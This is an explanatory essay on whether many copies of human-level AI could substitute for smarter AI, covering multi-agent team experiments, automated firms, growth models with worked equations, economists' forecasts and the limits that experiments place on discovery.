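The teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and arrangements, but the results varied widely. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, so one agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third examined its operations. A coordinator then combined the findings. This raised success by 81% relative to a single agent.

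In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting them. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent was doing necessary work. Messages between the agents used computing power that they needed for thinking, and success fell by 39% to 70%, depending on the kind of team.

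On the financial tasks, single agents running Anthropic's models succeeded 28% of the time, and those running OpenAI's models 46.5%. Given the same number of rounds as the single agents, teams of the Anthropic models with a coordinator succeeded 63.6% of the time. For this kind of work, a few coordinated weaker agents did replace a better one, although the same number of rounds may not cost the same in dollars.

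Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the results. More capable AI models did better in every arrangement, but the number of agents had no reliable effect of its own. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and communication still used resources. In the office work, however, single agents completed 63% of the tasks and one kind of team still did slightly better. The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in new results, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

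Checking also mattered. Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2, and teams with a coordinator who could catch mistakes scored 4.4. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing roughly 10% to 30% more often than a single agent.

These experiments used at most four agents at a time, and models from 2025 or earlier. More importantly, they held the budget fixed, so they show whether dividing a given amount of computing among several agents is worthwhile, but not how much a company would gain by paying for a hundred more agents. A company with spare chips might accept a lot of waste to finish a valuable job sooner.

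*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes larger teams of agents that built software applications. As the teams grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose, while total token use kept growing. This implies that a team of 80 would use more tokens per agent, though it could still succeed, and better organization might change the team size at which this use is lowest. The result suggests that a million copies would work best as many small teams with limited contact, if the work allows it. Human researchers also waste effort by duplicating each other's work, which economists represent in growth models with the duplication parameter λ.

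### What copies can do that human teams can't

Copies also have advantages that human workers lack. The best-known account of them is Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which describes companies where human-level AIs do every job, from junior engineer to chief executive. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, developed it with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is only 25% sure that such companies would work roughly as the essay says.

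The simplest advantage is that a company can copy its best worker. Suppose the best of a firm's 1,000 engineers is five times as productive as the average. If the firm could replace them all with copies of the best, it would get five times as much work from the same number of engineers. The cost of training is also spread over every copy, so it would be worth giving the original several PhDs' worth of expertise and detailed knowledge of all the company's software. A firm would rarely pay for so much education for a human employee, because it would benefit from only one career and the employee might leave.

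Patel points out that companies could copy whole teams as well. A human team that works unusually well together can take on only a few projects at a time, but a company could copy an equally good team of AIs, with its habits and shared knowledge intact, to take on a thousand. This would remove much of the delay that Brooks described, because each newcomer would already know everything the original team member knew.

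Copies of an AI chief executive could also replace middle managers. At Google, Patel's example, Sundar Pichai cannot personally supervise some 200,000 employees and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of an AI chief executive could review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation. They would also share the same aims, whereas human managers may care more about their own careers than about the firm. The argument holds only if the original has the right aims. Patel accepts that shareholders would find it harder to control an AI management that knew far more about the company than they did.

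Kim and colleagues tested teams of agents that were all copies of the same model, and the teams still lost a great deal to poor coordination. Agents with the same weights can have different information, and each has to compress what it has learned into a short message for the others. Patel expects future models to avoid this by exchanging their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication. In a footnote, though, Patel suggests that companies may want to keep some limit on communication, because having to be brief forces an AI, like a person, to work out what matters.

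Copies could also share what they learn. A human expert needs years to pass on a skill, and much of it is lost when the expert retires. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies and then absorbs what each has learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Together, a million copies could gain a million years of experience in one year, and each could start the next year with the most useful parts of it.

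That would be a large change from how an ordinary language model works. Its weights stay the same while its copies are running, so a lesson one copy learns reaches the others only if someone records it in shared notes or the developer trains the model again. Notes already work for simple facts, such as which command restarts a server, but they work less well for the judgment people acquire over a career. It is also unclear how easily an AI could combine millions of separate experiences without losing most of the detail.

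Successful automated companies could copy themselves too. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that today's best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every industry because they consist of people, who can't be copied. An automated company could start a hundred new divisions with the same culture and working methods, then put more money into the ones that did best. Patel thinks markets would still be necessary, because a company that grows too large can lose touch with what customers want. Companies would find the right answers through profit and loss, which is a much slower check than a software test.

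Some of these advantages come only from the number of copies, so they would remain under a capability ceiling. A firm could still have a thousand copies of its best engineer or its best team. It is less clear that it could still have a central AI in charge. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for such an AI, which would simulate the results of thousands of strategies and learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision in the company. No human executive could hold all that in mind, and a committee could do so only by dividing it up. A firm whose AIs were limited to the level of top experts might therefore be able to fill every role except the central one.

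## Would an economy of human-level copies grow much faster?

If copies of a human-level AI could fill most jobs, companies could expand without waiting for new workers to grow up and learn a trade. In several economists' models of this scenario, economic growth (the yearly rise in the output of goods and services after inflation) becomes at least ten times as fast as today. Most economists forecast far slower growth over the next ten or fifteen years. The disagreement is mainly about robots, investment and how quickly businesses change, and much less about how intelligent AI becomes.

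### Why growth now depends on people

Economists often describe production with an equation like this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output. K is capital, the machines, buildings, software and other things people make in order to produce more. L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, which determines how much a given set of machines and workers can produce. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on capital. In a competitive economy, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put that share at 40% in the United States, which leaves 60% for workers.

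With α at 0.4, doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. A bakery with ten bakers may gain a lot from a second oven but very little from a tenth, because nobody is free to use it. The extra ovens also wear out and need replacing. If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, all investment eventually goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops.

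Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from better technology. In the most advanced economies, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, as Tom Davidson notes in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and that rate shows no sign of rising.

### When companies can build workers

An AI worker is itself a piece of capital. A company that wants more of them buys chips, and robots if the work is physical. Investment can then double capital and labor together, and output doubles too. In the simplest case, output becomes proportional to capital:

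Y = A × K

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, point out that A now has a simple meaning. It is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth then depends on how much of this output people invest instead of consuming, and on how fast machines wear out:

growth rate = share of output invested × A − share of capital that wears out each year

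Suppose a fully equipped AI worker produces $100,000 worth of goods and services a year. Its cost includes chips, a power supply, a robot body if the job needs one, and whatever buildings and tools it uses. If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth depends on that cost as follows:

| Cost of one fully equipped AI worker | Growth per year, without any new technology |
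|---|---|
| $350,000 | 2% |
| $200,000 | 7.5% |
| $100,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 45% |

The US economy now has about $350,000 of capital for every $100,000 of yearly output. If an AI worker producing $100,000 a year needed that much capital, growth would be no faster than today, although it would no longer require new technology or more people. For explosive growth, which researchers usually put at 30% a year or more, the worker would have to cost about $71,000, so that it produced output worth its own cost in less than nine months. The cost would have to be even lower because chips become obsolete much faster than buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* notes that at 30% a year the world economy would double every two to three years.

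Better technology would lower the cost of AI workers, so growth would accelerate. For example, if the cost fell from $100,000 to $80,000, growth would rise from 20% to 26%. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

Some inputs are fixed, however, because they can't be built. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. In the long run, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of production that depends on fixed inputs. If technology improves by 1% a year and labor makes up two-thirds of production, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If AI replaces labor, natural resources are the only fixed input left. If they account for 5% of production, the same 1% progress produces 20% annual growth. Trammell and Korinek put the share below 5%,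 and note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. They think resources could eventually hold growth back, but that this is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in a working paper on machine intelligence. Trammell and Korinek build on it to show that the change can happen even if AI workers don't become cheaper, because if machines that can do every job are available at some fixed price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count the rapid expansion of an AI workforce among the main causes of faster growth, along with the jump in output from automating many jobs quickly.

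### When AI does the research too

Technology comes largely from research, and AI could speed that up as well. Growth models usually describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves, R is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. The duplication parameter λ determines how much additional researchers speed up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers repeat some of each other's work or have to wait for the same results.

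The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above zero, existing knowledge makes research faster, as when a new microscope helps biologists. If φ is below zero, the loss of easy discoveries already made outweighs this benefit, and progress slows as technology advances.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

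If φ is less than 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last, so technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The steady rate is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/(1−φ). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about one-third in 2020. On that estimate, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year, so long-run growth in technology depends on population growth.

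Suppose technology has been improving by 1% a year, and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, which gives the ratio of one-third, technology at first improves by 10% a year. If research effort then stays constant, technology is 59% better after ten years, but its growth has slowed to 2.5% a year and continues to fall.

The ratio is also one-third if λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, but then growth starts at only 3.2%, and technology is about 30% better after ten years. Trammell and Korinek point out that economists can estimate the ratio from the data, but not the two parameters separately. So nobody knows how large the initial burst would be.

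Research effort that keeps growing has a much larger effect. If it doubled every year, technology would eventually improve by 26% a year, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26. Such doubling could continue for a while, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing at least that fast. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software became as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. But someone has to pay for the chips, so their number can't keep doubling every year unless the economy also grows very fast.

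The longer-run question is therefore whether better technology pays for enough new researchers to produce the next improvement. Suppose AI does all the research, but production still needs people and the population is constant. Output then rises in step with technology, and so does the amount of AI research it can pay for. With R proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If technology starts out improving by 10% a year and λ is 1, φ determines what happens next:

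| φ | Growth at the start | After technology has doubled | After it has doubled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| −2 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1, stays steady if the sum equals 1, and slows down if it is less than 1. With λ at 1, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues corresponds to a φ of −2, so automating research alone would bring a burst of progress that then fades.

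Automating production as well changes the result, because capital then grows exponentially even without new technology. Research effort therefore grows exponentially too, and each discovery makes capital grow faster. Trammell and Korinek find that growth in this case accelerates no matter how hard ideas become to find. If AI does all the research but only part of production, growth accelerates when λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1 − α, where α is capital's share of production. With the ratio at one-third, capital, including AI, would have to account for more than two-thirds of production, compared with about 40% today.

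As further evidence, Davidson's report notes that growth rates have risen greatly over the past 10,000 years, and even over the past 300. One explanation is that a larger population had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported a larger population. This loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because companies would have a strong incentive to spend extra income on more AI workers.

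### How strong are these models?

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They conclude that none decisively rules it out, and that growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labor. The Foundation for American Innovation considers both their paper and Davidson's report useful as thought experiments but limited in method. The models apply equations fitted to ordinary economies to one in which nobody needs to work. Besiroglu's opponent in the Asterisk debate *The Great Inflection?* warns that a simplification that is harmless in ordinary times may cause problems in such an economy.

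The case for much faster growth is weakest on research. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which adding researchers can raise the growth rate only to some maximum, perhaps because experiments must be done one after another. In those models, ten million copies would reach the maximum sooner but could not exceed it. Researchers may also need information that only real economic activity provides, such as how a drug affects patients or how a new machine fails in use.

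AI could also weaken the incentive to develop new products. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit for some years before a competitor produces a better one. If AI shortens that period to a few months, developing the product may no longer be worthwhile.

On the other hand, copying might make research more productive than the historical figures suggest. As more people have gone into research, the average researcher has probably become less able, because the most gifted people were likely to be in research already. Copies of one excellent researcher would all be as able as the original. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu corrected for the decline in average ability in 2024 and estimated λ/(1−φ) at about three-fifths instead of one-third. The ratio also varies between fields, and for semiconductors it may be about 5.

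### Why the models cannot separate number from quality

These results require only that AI can do the work people do, including physical work in the cases with the fastest growth, and that its chips and robots are cheap enough. A capability ceiling at the human level would therefore not by itself prevent explosive growth in any of these models, but it would affect how quickly AI became able to do every job and how much each AI worker cost.

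But the models had to produce this result, because they count AI in human-equivalents. A copy that does the work of three engineers counts as three engineers, whether it thinks three times as fast, works three times as many hours or has ideas that none of the three would have had. If R rises from one million to ten million, the equation gives the same result whether nine million researchers of ordinary ability were added or the original million became ten times as productive. It also assumes that enough researchers can always make the next discovery, which rules out problems that no number of people could solve.

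The models therefore show that human-level AI could be enough for very fast growth if discoveries continue to depend on effort as they have in the past. The models can't rule out further gains from better minds.

One way to include quality is to let it change λ or φ instead of R. Trammell and Korinek suggest that a large, well-integrated AI system might waste less effort than the same computing power divided among separate minds, much as people in a laboratory achieve more than people on isolated farms, which would give it a higher λ. A hundredfold increase in research effort makes research 10 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and 32 times as fast if λ is 0.75.

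A larger mind might also have a higher φ. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues argued in 2019 that ideas may become harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few existing ideas at once. For an AI that could combine hundreds, a growing stock of knowledge might help more than it hindered. Intelligence above the human level could plausibly affect growth in this way, but nobody has measured the effect.

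### What economists expect in the next few years

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, calculated what different amounts of AI use would do to the US economy by 2030. They multiply four numbers to approximate the gain in productivity:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × how widely people use it × saving per task

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all work, and businesses use it for 60% of that half, so AI performs 30% of all work, or almost half of today's cognitive work. Each task costs about 55% less, which enters the formula as 0.8 because the model measures savings in logarithms. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. Output rises by more than that, to 32% above its level without AI, because companies also invest in extra capital. Growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

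The other two scenarios are much milder. In the "substantial" one, AI performs 12% of all work and output is 8.3% higher by 2030. In the "modest" one, AI performs 4% and output is 1.6% higher. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to any of the three scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's likely abilities and use, and the median answers gave a result close to the substantial scenario.

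Much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from the numbers they put into such formulas. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula with different inputs and reached very different conclusions.

Models with more feedback produce faster growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year at about 50% to 70%. But Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the tasks machines can't yet do will be weak links that hold back the rest of the economy. Bayesian Investor's critical reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), says growth still reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario,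 and predicts at least 30% by then.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, the experts expected growth of around 4%. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the medians for 2050 in that scenario as 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts.

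AI has advanced a lot since February 2026, so the overall forecast of 2.5% may already be out of date. The forecast for rapid progress should be less so, because it already assumes such advances. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about how rich the population will be before choosing a growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

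Moll has bet money on this view, on terms given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%.

| Source | Amount or ability of AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
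| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Performs 4% of all work by 2030 | Less than half a point above normal |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Performs 30% of all work by 2030 | 15% a year by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Has automated 30% of useful tasks | May exceed 20% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, overall | Whatever each person expects | 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid | Surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks | About 4% a year |
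| Moll and Imas | Abilities continue to grow explosively | 4% to 5% a year for 10 to 15 years |

More intelligent AI does not go with faster growth in these estimates. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI is better than people at many tasks, including physical ones, and the experts expect 4% growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs less than half of cognitive work and no physical work, and growth reaches 15%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 15% comes at the end of a steep rise in a scenario and is not a forecast. Still, a difference this large must come mostly from assumptions about the economy.

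### Would higher intelligence change the forecasts?

Physical work is the most important obstacle to double-digit growth. About 38% of American workers are in occupations that Korinek and colleagues classify as non-cognitive, such as construction, transport and food preparation. Their paper leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason its scenarios stop at 2030.

A calculation like Amdahl's law shows how much physical work could limit growth. In a simple example, people do all the work in an economy, 62% of it cognitive and 38% physical, and neither kind can replace the other. If AI did all the cognitive work for free and everyone moved to physical jobs, output could rise to at most 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6 times its old level. That would be growth of less than 7% a year if spread over 15 years, or about 21% a year over five. Either way, growth from this source would then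 stop until robots could do the physical work.

The limit is looser if people can partly replace one kind of work with the other. With the degree of replacement that Korinek and colleagues assume, output in this imaginary economy could rise about sevenfold in 15 years, or 14% a year. Economists who agree completely about AI could therefore still disagree about whether growth would reach double digits, because the degree of replacement is hard to measure.

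More intelligent AI might design better robots, but so might a very large number of human-level engineers. Higher intelligence would make a clear difference only if good robots depended on ideas that those engineers would not find in time. Once a design existed, someone would still have to build factories to produce the robots.

Growth also depends on how quickly companies invest, because they have to raise money for chips, power stations and robots before these can produce anything. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the return on it, which is more than people's normal saving over five years would provide. They justify this by noting that companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it in a year or two. Power stations and factories often take longer. Moll and Imas add that companies will invest only if they expect buyers for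 the output, and doubt that there will be enough.

In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, so it is evidently possible to build factories, roads and power lines that fast. But those countries could buy or copy existing technology, whereas the most advanced economies would have to invent theirs. More intelligent AI could help them invent it and could lower the cost of each AI worker, but it could not make households save more.

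Adoption may take longer than invention. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, businesses used AI for about 10% of the work it could affect. The extreme scenario requires 60% by 2030. If the figure reached only 20% and everything else in the scenario stayed the same, the productivity gain would fall from about 14% to 5%.

Greater ability raises the share of tasks that AI can affect, but the formula's maximum for that share is 62%, and an AI that could do all cognitive work as well as people would already reach it. If businesses then used that AI everywhere, with the same saving per task, productivity would rise by roughly 30%, twice the gain in the extreme scenario. More intelligence could still reduce the cost of each task, but so could cheaper copies.

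Better AI might also be easier to adopt, because it could learn a company's software and habits without much help. But a good human employee can do that too, so it doesn't require more than human-level intelligence. Higher intelligence would do little about laws that require a doctor's signature or managers who protect their departments.

Having more AI copies would not stop customers from preferring people for some work. Trammell and Korinek say this may remain true of childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. If people spend a growing share of their income on such services, total growth slows even while the automated part of the economy grows quickly. Moll and Imas therefore include continued high spending on automated goods among the assumptions needed for double-digit growth.

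Finally, gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, can miss much of what AI provides. Suppose a family replaces a tutor who costs $1,000 a month with an equally good AI that costs $10. If statisticians recognize the two as the same service, they count the fall in price as growth. If they treat the AI as an ordinary software subscription, measured output may fall by $990 even though the child learns just as much. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI used for unpaid work at home, since most of it lies outside GDP. But the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that heavy spending on data centers can also make AI's immediate contribution look larger than it is.

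Higher intelligence could matter a great deal without changing the growth forecasts, mainly because of how GDP is measured. GDP values a new medicine at roughly what people pay for it, which may be very little once the patent expires. A cure that no number of human-level researchers could have found might save millions of lives but barely affect the growth rate.

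## What would intelligence above the human level add?

Economists' growth models treat one excellent researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. This may be wrong for the hardest problems, where a discovery can depend on an idea that none of the ordinary researchers would ever have. But ideas in medicine and physics also have to be tested in experiments, which take as long for a genius as for anyone else. The value of intelligence above the human level therefore varies between fields. The best evidence so far comes from mathematics, where nobody has to wait for experiments.

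### Better brains and bigger populations

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared what a species gains from better brains with what it gains from more of them. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people went to the Moon. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when a larger one is useful, so Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. The same seems true within our species, since the mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the average person's scientific work without a brain twice the average size. If AI is similar, a better design might get much more out of the same chips than a thousand ordinary copies would.

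People also outnumber chimpanzees and can talk and write, so numbers and communication partly explain the Moon landing. Yudkowsky answers that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. Bostrom makes a similar argument about elephants.

Nobody knows whether a similar barrier lies above the human level. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, which Yudkowsky discusses, no such barrier exists, and any mind as able as a person's can think about anything thinkable. A person with a pencil can carry out every step a computer can, but at one step a second, they would need more than 3,000 years to reproduce one second's work by a chip that performs 100 billion operations a second. Some ideas may be too long or complicated for people to work through in practice, even if nothing rules them out in principle.

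Yudkowsky also thinks that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. It seems to him that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although far more scientists were at work. If this is because problems have become harder, or because each discovery has to wait for the one before it, a million copies would face the same difficulty. But Yudkowsky also suggests human reasons that might not apply to copies. Older scientists may resist new ideas until they retire, and newcomers may not try to do great work in a field that already has its heroes.

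Yudkowsky's other evidence, Kasparov's victory over the World Team at chess, is weaker than it first seemed. In a footnote added later, he points out that Kasparov could apparently read the team's online discussions during the game.

### Questions that ordinary workers cannot answer

A simple economic model shows how a problem could be out of reach for any number of ordinary workers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, place all questions along a line, with one known answer at the center. Questions close together have similar answers. A routine worker guesses from the known answer, and the guess becomes less reliable as the distance *d* from it grows. A genius can work out the exact answer to any question, but with more effort the further away it is:

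value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q

value of a genius's answer = 1 − ηd²

Here q is the distance from a known answer at which a guess becomes useless, and η measures how much effort a genius needs. Suppose q is 0.25 and η is 2. At a distance of 0.05, the routine worker's answer is worth 0.8 and the genius's 0.995. At 0.3, the routine worker has nothing useful to offer, while the genius's answer is still worth 0.82. A million routine workers would do no better, because they all guess from the same known answer.

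When geniuses are scarce, a manager in this example should assign them to questions just beyond the routine workers' reach, because the most distant questions take so much effort that their answers are worth less. If AI geniuses become plentiful, human geniuses should move to the most distant questions, and AI eventually takes over the routine work as well.

The model assumes a gap between the two kinds of worker without proving it exists. Its routine workers can never add to what is known, but in real research thousands of small additions may make a distant question answerable. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that AI geniuses are at most as efficient as human ones. The model is therefore a good reason to prefer AI capped at the level of top experts to AI capped at the level of the median worker, but it doesn't cover AI more capable than top experts.

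One way to extend the model to superhuman intelligence is to lower η below the human value. With η at 2, a genius's effort outweighs the value of the answer beyond a distance of about 0.7. For an AI that needed only a quarter of the effort, that limit would be twice as far. But at a distance of 0.05, the AI's answers would be worth only 0.004 more than the genius's. If the model is roughly right, superhuman ability would matter a great deal at the edge of knowledge and hardly at all in everyday work.

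### What limits discovery when intelligence is plentiful?

In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence alone can solve most problems, a belief he calls "thinkism." He argues that no AI could learn how cells age just by reading every published paper, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than experiments, but someone has to check a simulated cell against real cells, which grow at their own pace. Kelly accepts that a very intelligent AI would speed up science, and that it might ask questions no person would.

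Kelly aimed this argument at superintelligence, but it applies equally to many copies of human-level AI, since they would also have to wait for the cells to grow. Greater ability might even help more than greater numbers here. If a project takes 20 experiments, each lasting a month and depending on the one before, extra researchers could not shorten it much. A researcher who chose experiments well enough to need only five would finish in five months.

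Yudkowsky has a useful test for whether a field is short of thinking, which is whether its equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night, so their equipment must sit idle much of the time. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so they have to wait their turn. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, they might just spend more time waiting for telescopes.

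Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence would help in each field, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". Extra intelligence adds little when something else limits progress, which may be the speed of the physical world, missing data, laws and customs, or the laws of physics. Some systems are also so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. But intelligence can remove some of these limits over time. For example, an AI could invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals.

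Amodei, who used to be a biologist, thinks returns to intelligence are high in biology. About one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, arguably produces more than half of the field's progress. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries are also made later than they could have been. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

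These are good reasons to want more researchers as able as the best people, but weaker reasons to want superhuman ones, since people did eventually make the discoveries. A million copies of an excellent biologist might have noticed in 1990 how CRISPR could be used.

Better ideas can also shorten experiments. To detect a drug's effect reliably, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each of two groups:

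patients per group = 16 ÷ (size of the effect)²

A trial of a weak drug, with an effect 0.2 times the normal variation between patients, needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a strong one, with an effect of 0.8, needs only 25. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so its trials have to be very large, whereas the mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months. He expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very skeptical that it could achieve 100 years' worth in one.

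AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a partial test of these views. In 2013 Yudkowsky believed that if pure thought could predict these shapes, molecular machines would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold's creators have since won a Nobel Prize, but no such machines have followed, and drug development is still slow. That fits Kelly's view better, although AlphaFold has only one superhuman skill and cannot plan a research program.

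### Star scientists and small teams

Research on human scientists can at least measure how much ability matters within the human range. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, comparing these coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors, so the total loss equaled the output of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own.

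Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. The coauthors' output fell further when they worked on topics close to the star's. It fell no further when the star had been well connected to the US government's main funder of medical research, which suggests that they had not mainly lost access to money and contacts.

Star scientists can also hold others back. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later study in which, after a star died, papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8%. These papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many were by newcomers to the field. If one eminent person can discourage outsiders, a million copies of that person, all with the same favorite theories, might discourage them much more.

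In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it was based on. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so differences in who joins each kind of team don't fully explain it.

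This finding counts against putting a million copies on one giant project, but their owner could divide them into small teams instead. If AI ability were capped at the level of top experts, the owner could also put a copy that able on every team. These studies covered only human scientists, so any conclusion about ability beyond that of the best people is an extrapolation.

### What did AI's mathematics in 2026 require?

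If an AI solves a problem that people had failed to solve, it may have had better ideas, worked faster, or tried more problems and approaches. In mathematics, it is sometimes possible to tell which.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The achievement was one of speed and breadth, since at three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken almost six years of expert work in several areas.

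OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 also looks mainly like wide search. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians have far more open problems than they have time for, and many of the 372 may have needed only a few weeks of a good specialist's attention. Solving a problem that specialists had worked on for decades would be better evidence of unusual ability.

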